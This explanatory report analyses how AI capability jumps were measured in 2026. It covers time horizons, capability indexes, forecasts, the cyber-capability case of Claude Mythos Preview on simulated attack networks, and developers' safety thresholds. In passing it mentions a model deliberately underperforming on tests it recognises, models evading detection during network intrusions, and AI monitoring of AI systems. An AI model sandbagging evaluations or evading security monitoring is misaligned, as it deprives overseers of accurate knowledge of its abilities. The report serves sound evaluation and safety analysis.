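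The slope could be biased if the people who tried the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, because the human times on those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks, difficulty for AI barely increased between two minutes and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress through the easy range could look like an acceleration that soon ended.

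The most serious difficulty is measuring performance on long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR had only 19 software tasks that it expected to take people over eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress, so the measurement could not show whether the model was half a year ahead of the trend or half a year behind.

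Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Testing is also slow. METR skips some models entirely, needs at least one or two weeks to test each of the others, and may publish much later. For example, METR (2026) had concluded by 23 September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but the public did not learn this until 9 November.

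METR's newer tests include work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

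In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between AI performance on tests and on real work is enormous. OpenAI and Google have published time horizons for work inside their own companies. Naam calculates that an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

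Naam makes a strong case against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an AI can take over, but the case is weaker against using horizons to detect jumps in dangerous abilities. Hacking is more like the tasks in METR's tests than everyday research is, because a hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, while everyday research is full of vague requests.

### The index in late 2026

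On 8 October 2026, Stewart wrote that the upward trend in the ECI "continues unabated". A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that the previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169 and describes the new score as above the earlier trend. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days.

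Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, it would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026. A score of 174 is more than five months ahead of that trend, if GPT-5 was on it.

This result looks above the trend and may be the start of a change in slope. Two developers reached the same score at nearly the same time, which makes a fluke in one company's model less likely. But both models took many of the same tests, so a flaw in those tests could have raised both scores. In the spring, Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two major releases were also above the trend, and the same check would be useful after these two models.

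New results can also change old scores on the index, because the method estimates all models and benchmarks together. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November its score was 169. Anyone who compared Fable 5.2 with the earlier figure would have found a jump of eight points instead of five. Analysts can avoid this by taking both scores from the same version of the index.

Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Despite the higher scores, none met the standard the organisation expects of its staff. A pass mark, like an all-or-nothing score, can hide improvement below it, so this result is compatible with a real jump in ability.

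### Forecasts as a baseline for surprise

A capability jump is progress that is larger or faster than people expected, so it helps to know what they expected. A trend line is one baseline, but it reflects only past scores. Forecasters can also consider a planned data centre, a new training method or a benchmark that is about to saturate. If they write down a range of outcomes in advance, they can't later claim to have expected a result outside it.

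Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows that predicting AI progress is both useful and difficult. Cotra expected the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours.

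In November, METR's best measured time horizon for a public model was 27 hours, close to the original forecast and far below the revised one. Cotra may have overreacted to one noisy result. But METR had replaced its tasks with harder ones, and Cotra had doubted that METR would be able to measure the true horizon at all, so the result doesn't settle how accurate either forecast was.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate how fast AI will progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, which came out that month, reached less than two and a half hours.

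Underestimates have been more common lately. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September.

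This record makes surprising results weaker evidence of a jump. Ordinary progress should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 90th percentile about 10% of the time. Suppose a real jump would exceed it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so seeing such a result raises a 10% chance of a jump to 47%. But if the forecaster is so cautious that ordinary progress exceeds that level 40% of the time, the ratio is 2 and the chance rises only to 18%.

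Evaluators could correct for this by checking how often results have passed each forecaster's limits before, and widening or raising the ranges to match. They would need many forecasts, and the correction could overshoot if forecasters have already learned from their mistakes. They could also set the tasks, tools and computing budget when people make their forecasts, and keep a copy of the old test to run alongside any replacement. With that copy, METR could have scored Cotra's forecast on the tasks Cotra had in mind, at least until models solved nearly all of them.

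## A documented case: the jump in cyber capability in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described its scores as a "striking leap" over its predecessor's. The company offered it only to selected partners, largely because of the model's hacking ability. Over the next eight months, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to measure the leap, and later models showed which of their early readings had been right.

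### Anthropic's index in April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Anthropic ECI, or AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are private. Anthropic's data and Epoch AI's have few tests and models in common, so scores on the two indexes aren't comparable.

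Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of its own best models, one before a breakpoint and one after. It tried three breakpoints, and the second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

A single high score could produce most of this range. Anthropic later calculated that its models up to Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. Suppose the underlying pace never changed and one model simply scored 5.8 points too high. The slope ratio then depends on how many months the analyst counts as recent:

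| Length of the recent period | Apparent pace (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 |

One off-trend result over a short period could produce a ratio close to 4.3 even if the slope had not changed, so the ratio alone does not show that the rate of progress had quadrupled. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

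The score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so they could show that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. When Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, the model's score varied widely. A different, equally reasonable set of benchmarks could also have made its lead look larger or smaller.

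Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check to see whether its method would flag every new model as a break from the trend. For each earlier release date, the company rebuilt the index from the data that existed then and looked for a departure from the trend. If the method had flagged half of all past releases, its alarm for Mythos Preview would mean little. But Anthropic described the check without giving its result. Even a result with no false alarms would have been limited evidence, because the old trend contained just eight models. A method that falsely flags 31% of releases would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the eight.

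### One leap or a faster pace?

Anthropic interviewed the people who had built the model and concluded that the gains came from human research, without significant help from AI. If so, the jump may have been a one-time gain that did not speed up the next advance. The company shared more detail with outside reviewers but not with the public, so most readers could not check this explanation.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 and placed it about 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal error. At the old pace, that is less than a month ahead, compared with about five months for Mythos Preview. This score did not establish a return to normal, because Opus 4.7 was the weaker of two models that came out in the same month and could not show what Anthropic's next leading model would score. It was more useful as a check on the index, because if changes to the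 benchmarks had inflated all recent scores, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the line too.

The next leading model, Claude Mythos 5, came out on 9 June. At the old pace, Anthropic's models would not have reached Mythos Preview's level until September. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 calls it the most capable model the company had trained, so Mythos Preview's high score is very unlikely to have been a fluke.

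Telling a one-off step from a faster pace is harder. After a one-off step of 5.8 points, later models would stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If the pace had also doubled in April, later models would be about 8.1 points above the line in June and 13.7 in November. With error bars as wide as those for Mythos Preview, nobody could have seen the difference in June, but it might have been visible by November.

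Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was on the "expected trendline", and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next models, puts them right on the index's "Mythos-era trend". These statements are less reassuring than they sound, because a trend line that runs through Mythos Preview already includes the jump.

### The gap depends on the test

The index measures general ability. Anthropic's hacking tests showed anything from a small improvement to an enormous one, and the clearest comparison came on 28 May in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. These results are for models without safeguards:

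| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw from a description | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average points out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finds at least a crash, with no clues | similar to 4.8 | 38.5% | 76.7% |

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. ExploitBench gives points for partial progress towards an exploit, while the Firefox row counts only complete ones. The Firefox test used an old version of the browser with some of its protections removed.

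An evaluator using only CyberGym would have seen routine progress, while one using only the Firefox test would have seen an ability appear almost from nothing. CyberGym probably understates the gap because it is close to saturation and some of its descriptions are too vague for any model to identify the right flaw. Another standard test, Cybench, was no longer useful. Anthropic ran 35 of its challenges, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts.

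The Firefox result comes from 250 trials, but nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so the trials are far from 250 independent pieces of evidence. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, the model still beat its predecessors. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, did better without the two flaws than with them. Anthropic suspects that it had recognised them as promising, failed to exploit them, and neglected easier ones.

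### What the UK institute measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran private tests that Anthropic had not designed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* starts with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

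Those challenges test one skill at a time. AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

The share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to three in ten, while the average number of steps completed rose by only 38%. Judged by the average, Mythos Preview seems a large improvement on an earlier model that already got halfway through the attack, and AISI accordingly called it a step up in a field that was "already rapidly improving". The completed attempts show that a model could now carry out the whole attack without help.

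Mythos Preview could not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Neither network had anyone defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* placed these results in a longer record. AISI estimates a time horizon for hacking from a set of smaller tasks, using an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months,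 so the revision did not depend on a single model's result.

Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above both trends. Nobody could measure how far above, because the test had too few hard tasks. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and without failures on long tasks, a fitted curve can't locate the model's limit.

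AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, compared with up to 100 million in the simulated networks. The lower limit understates what current models can do, but without it they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Another weakness is that AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI concluded that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

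The May update also revealed that AISI had since received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in its development. It scored higher:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between the checkpoints on either network, taken separately. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Still, the later checkpoint was ahead on both networks and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. Evaluators who test each named model only once can miss an improvement like this.

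### Was the leap overhyped?

Some early reactions were dramatic. The blogger thezvi conceded in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless, but expected that general access to this model would give attackers exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth".

A sceptic could make a good case against such claims. Anthropic was selling the model and had chosen most of the benchmarks. GPT-5.5 matched it on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Older and cheaper tools could already find many of the same flaws, and discoveries of new flaws had surged at the same time as spending. The simulated networks had no defenders. Above all, attacks had not risen as much as the warnings suggested they would.

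Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested much of this case in June. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The claim that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview came partly from a confusion over names. Some testers had used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received the later one. Several of the benchmarks used in the comparison were also near saturation, so the two models scored similarly. Newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench, showed a clear difference between them.

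Epoch AI's index partly overlaps with the earlier evidence because it includes AISI's challenges and networks and one of Anthropic's benchmarks. The networks and that benchmark were among the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead, so treating Anthropic, AISI and Epoch AI as three separate confirmations would count some results twice. But AISI's private tests alone are enough to answer the charge that Anthropic had picked flattering benchmarks, and the sceptics were wrong about exploit development.

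#### Finding flaws

Sceptics had a stronger case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The timing fits Mythos Preview's release, but Anthropic had also set aside up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort.

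The number of flaws found is roughly the amount of searching multiplied by the flaws found per unit of searching. May's total was about 3.6 times the baseline. Three times as much searching with a model that finds 20% more flaws per unit would produce that figure, and so would the same amount of searching with a model that finds 3.6 times as many. Separating these explanations would require running old and new models on the same software with the same budget. Organisations also take time to record the flaws they find, so part of April's rise may have come from earlier work.

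The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came closer to a direct comparison. They had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This is good evidence that those tools were already capable, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was no better, because a better model would also find little in code with few flaws left.

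AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This measures the models' sensitivity but not how often they raise false alarms. Suppose one piece of code in 10,000 contains a serious flaw, and a small model flags 90% of flawed pieces and 5% of sound ones. For every real flaw, it would raise about 500 false alarms that people would have to check. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

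Companies that used Mythos Preview were more enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's as well as Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite researchers but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz results are also evidence against the sceptics' view. The test gives models no clue about where a flaw is, and Mythos Preview found at least a crash on twice as many targets as Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks later. The results can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic designed the test and has kept it private. Together with the reports of fewer false alarms, they suggest a real but smaller improvement in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

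#### The attacks that did not come

The lack of a wave of attacks only weakly supported the sceptics, because few attackers could use Mythos Preview and open models lagged behind it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a gap of about seven months on The Last Ones. If that gap had stayed constant, open models would have reached Mythos Preview's April level around November.

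That date is only a rough guide, because AISI warned that the earlier gap can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. Open models are also much cheaper, which may matter more to criminals than the last few months of progress. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model.

Attackers may not need the newest abilities. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In late November, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The rise supports warnings about AI and hacking in general, but it doesn't show that anyone was using the abilities that had set Mythos Preview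 apart.

### The hardest network

The sceptics' remaining objection was that the simulated networks were too easy, so AISI spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder one, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route for models to find.

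| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra is strong even with so few runs, because 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if its true success rate were much below 74%.

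GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run but might have been close to success, and AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. It was already strong enough to nearly complete The Last Ones. AISI did not give a figure for how much harder Zero Energy was. It had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether Mythos 5 would have succeeded in June.

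Both Astra models had reached a 100% success rate, so that measure could no longer distinguish them. But GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less, which shows that time and cost can reveal progress after the success rate reaches its maximum.

Zero Energy answered only part of the sceptics' objection. The setup error put the models inside the network, though without login details, so the test is better evidence of how well they move through a network than of how well they break in from outside. Thesis9 also notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to navigate. AISI plans to test starting inside the network and starting outside it separately.

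The objection about defenders still stands. Irregular tested the models on evasion, or avoiding detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, success rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Evasion is the skill that matters most on a defended network, and it hardly improved, at least on this test, so a company with an alert security team may be in less danger than the Zero Energy result suggests.

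Benchmark results were similarly uneven. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports, while Mythos Preview had scored 9.9 out of 16 in the spring. On the version rebuilt with recent flaws, Astra scored only 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the perfect score overstated how reliably the model could exploit a newly public flaw.

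Even so, by December Mythos Preview was hard to describe as an isolated leap in hacking ability. GPT-5.5 had passed AISI's old trends within weeks, Mythos 5 had gone modestly further in June, and OpenAI's Astra models had beaten a harder network by the end of the year. Progress had clearly moved beyond the trends AISI fitted before April. It is uncertain whether it came in a few large steps or along a steeper line, because the tests that could have shown the difference kept saturating.

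### Early signs that held up, and some that misled

The earliest useful sign came before Mythos Preview. By February, AISI had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time, and Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through The Last Ones. A count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero until April. But AISI's February estimate was not made public until May, after two models had overtaken it. A government department with access to the figure had about three months' more notice than a company that relied on published results.

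By May, GPT-5.5, a second developer's model, had also exceeded both of AISI's trends. This made a fluke in one company's training or a flattering choice of tests a poor explanation for the jump. The second model's result was stronger evidence of a real jump than any further analysis of Mythos Preview's own score.

AISI's mistaken expectations were also informative. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, and AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year. These surprises would have been more useful if AISI had published a date or probability beforehand.

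The most quotable numbers were often the least reliable. A slope ratio of 4.3 came from the shortest possible recent period. The five hours reported in headlines about Zero Energy was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took a third of its median time. Some coverage compared those five hours with AISI's five months of work, but AISI spent that time building the network, and nobody had timed a human attacker on it.

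Users' first impressions were also unreliable. In the early weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it.

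## Written thresholds: what AI developers promised to watch for

OpenAI published a definition of its Critical level of hacking ability in April 2025, and was therefore able to declare in September 2026 that Astra had reached it. Anthropic had no written threshold for hacking when it announced Mythos Preview, so nobody could say whether the model had crossed one.

Both companies have a frontier safety framework, a public plan in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published such a plan by December 2025.

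### From a harm to a safeguard

A complete framework would connect each possible harm to a safeguard in six steps. For biological weapons, they might be:

1. The developer describes a harm scenario, such as a science graduate making and releasing a known germ.
2. It sets a capability threshold: a model that could significantly help that person succeed.
3. It chooses a test, such as comparing the laboratory plans of people who have the model with those of people who don't.
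4. It sets an alert threshold at a lower score, which triggers closer assessment.
5. It makes the gap between the two thresholds, the safety margin, wide enough to leave time to prepare.
6. It names the safeguards that must be working once a model reaches the capability threshold, such as filters on dangerous answers and protection against theft.

Stelling and colleagues propose that developers set numerical thresholds for safeguards as well as for dangerous capabilities. For example, once a test score reaches a set value, the filters might have to stop 99% of attempted misuse. A developer that could not meet the safeguard threshold would pause.

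The right safety margin depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a danger score rises by 14 points a year, the developer tests every three months, and new safeguards take four months to build. A model could pass the alert threshold just after a test, so the developer may need seven months to detect this and build the safeguards, and the score would rise by about 8 points in that time. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would have to double to about 16 points.

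A sudden jump in capability can cross the whole margin between an alert and a threshold at once. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's capability index, nine points more than Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. With an eight-point margin on that index, a developer could have gone from no alert to a crossed threshold in one release.

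Anterola and colleagues also connect a model's ability to the size of the harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the success rate and the harm per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $5 million in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million.

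If restricting the model to vetted customers prevents nine tenths of the added harm, the model adds only $12.5 million in harm. Unlike a threshold defined by ability, a threshold defined by harm therefore depends on who can use the model.

Researchers can check some of these numbers against past attacks for hacking, but not for advanced biological attacks, because the modern record contains practically none. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a working numerical threshold for biology. They also describe most of their inputs for hacking as illustrative.

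### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The wording is shortened.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | **High:** automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. **Critical:** exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
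| Biological weapons | **Known weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical training. **New weapons:** can replace scarce world-leading experts | **High:** gives novices meaningful help. **Critical:** gives expert-level help or works autonomously | Helps people with low to medium resources |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

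OpenAI was still using this hacking definition in September 2026, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July.

The three companies agree most closely on the lower biological level, although Anterola and colleagues warn that the companies share vague wording rather than a measurement. For hacking, OpenAI defines its levels by what the model can do, while DeepMind defines its threshold by added harm. A model that OpenAI would rate High might therefore fall below DeepMind's threshold if few people could use it.

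The promised responses also differ in strength. For known biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, limits on who can bypass them and security against theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or AI systems. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. It promises to delay development until it has a strong safety case, but only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

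In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the same results crossed one. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause.

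The scores are harsh partly because of the standard. Safety rules in aviation developed over decades of accidents, and Campos, one of the graders, had helped write the standard they used. The graders also marked what companies had written down, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. Anthropic's 34% is for a version it replaced two months later. But the finding about thresholds doesn't depend much on the marking scheme, because anyone can check that DeepMind's published definition gives no number for "severe".

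### Thresholds reached so far

By December 2026, the three companies had treated at least five thresholds as reached:

| Date | Company and model | Threshold | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with known biological weapons (ASL-3 safeguards) | Could not rule it out |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold for hacking | Test scores near the capability threshold |
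| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | High, biological | Precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, hacking | Tests, after a precautionary pause |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, future models | Automated AI research | Expected progress |

Only one of these five cases, OpenAI's rating of Astra, was a finding that a particular model had the dangerous ability in question. DeepMind's alert meant that a later model might soon reach the capability threshold, and Anthropic's latest decision concerns models it has not yet built.

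### Why "could not rule it out" makes alarms common

A developer can wait to act until tests show that a model is dangerous, or act unless tests show that it is safe. These rules lead to different decisions whenever the evidence is unclear, as it often is for biological weapons.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by measuring how much it improved people's laboratory protocols. Scores were 1.82 times as high with the model as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Both ratios were below 2, the threshold Anthropic had set in advance, yet the company kept the ASL-3 protections for both models. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 might have been noise.

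An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a ratio of 2 is dangerous and a trial's result has a standard error of 0.2. A developer that must be 95% confident that a model's true ratio is above 2 needs a result above about 2.33, while one that must be 95% confident that it is below 2 needs a result below about 1.67.

| True ratio | Alarm if danger must be shown | Alarm if danger must be ruled out |
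|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (safe) | 0.1% of trials | 56% of trials |
| 2.3 (dangerous) | 44% of trials | 99.9% of trials |

Requiring proof of danger would miss more than half of the models at 2.3. Requiring proof of safety instead would catch nearly all of them, but would also flag more than half of the models at 1.7. Under the earlier criterion formula, accepting those false alarms is sensible if a miss is far worse than some unnecessary filtering.

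More precise tests would let a cautious developer raise fewer false alarms. With a standard error of 0.1, the false alarm rate for a model at 1.7 would fall from 56% to about 9%. Larger trials would achieve this precision, but they would not correct for a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

As models improve, their true ability gets closer to the threshold, so precautionary alarms also become more common, even if no model is dangerous. A reader who takes each alarm as proof of danger will expect harm that may never come, and may then discount the next alarm. Developers could reduce this risk by always saying whether they have shown a danger, have failed to rule it out, or only expect it. OpenAI made this distinction with Astra.

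### Thresholds that moved or vanished

A model can also stop counting as dangerous because a company has changed its definition. In 2026, Anthropic changed its promises about hacking, new biological weapons and automated research.

#### Hacking

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic named sophisticated cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but said it was not yet clear where the threshold should be. In February 2026, six weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, the company dropped the category without settling on a threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues.

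This change removed Anthropic's unfulfilled promise to set a threshold, shortly before one would have been useful. It could not have hidden the crossing of a threshold, because Anthropic had never set one. Anthropic still tested the model's hacking ability and restricted its release, so the immediate response was cautious. But without a written rule, outsiders could not tell whether the restriction was required or when the company could lift it.

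#### New biological weapons

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its models might significantly help people trying to make such weapons but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had trouble ruling out that its models had crossed the threshold.

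The new wording is easier to test. A search engine might "significantly help" an expert, so the old phrase could cover almost anything. Anthropic now asks whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new threshold is also higher, and Anthropic could have kept the lower one as an alert.

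#### Automated research

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Its July policy also compares it with the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Suppose the expected pace is 14 points a year and the fastest past pace was 17. The old rule would require 28 points a year, twice the expected pace, and the new rule would require 34, twice the fastest past pace. Progress of 31 points a year would meet only the old rule.

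Anthropic also changed how likely further acceleration must be. The April version required that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, while the July version requires that this "seems likely". Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. They took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the company's next risk report, in which Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold.

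#### Revision or retreat?

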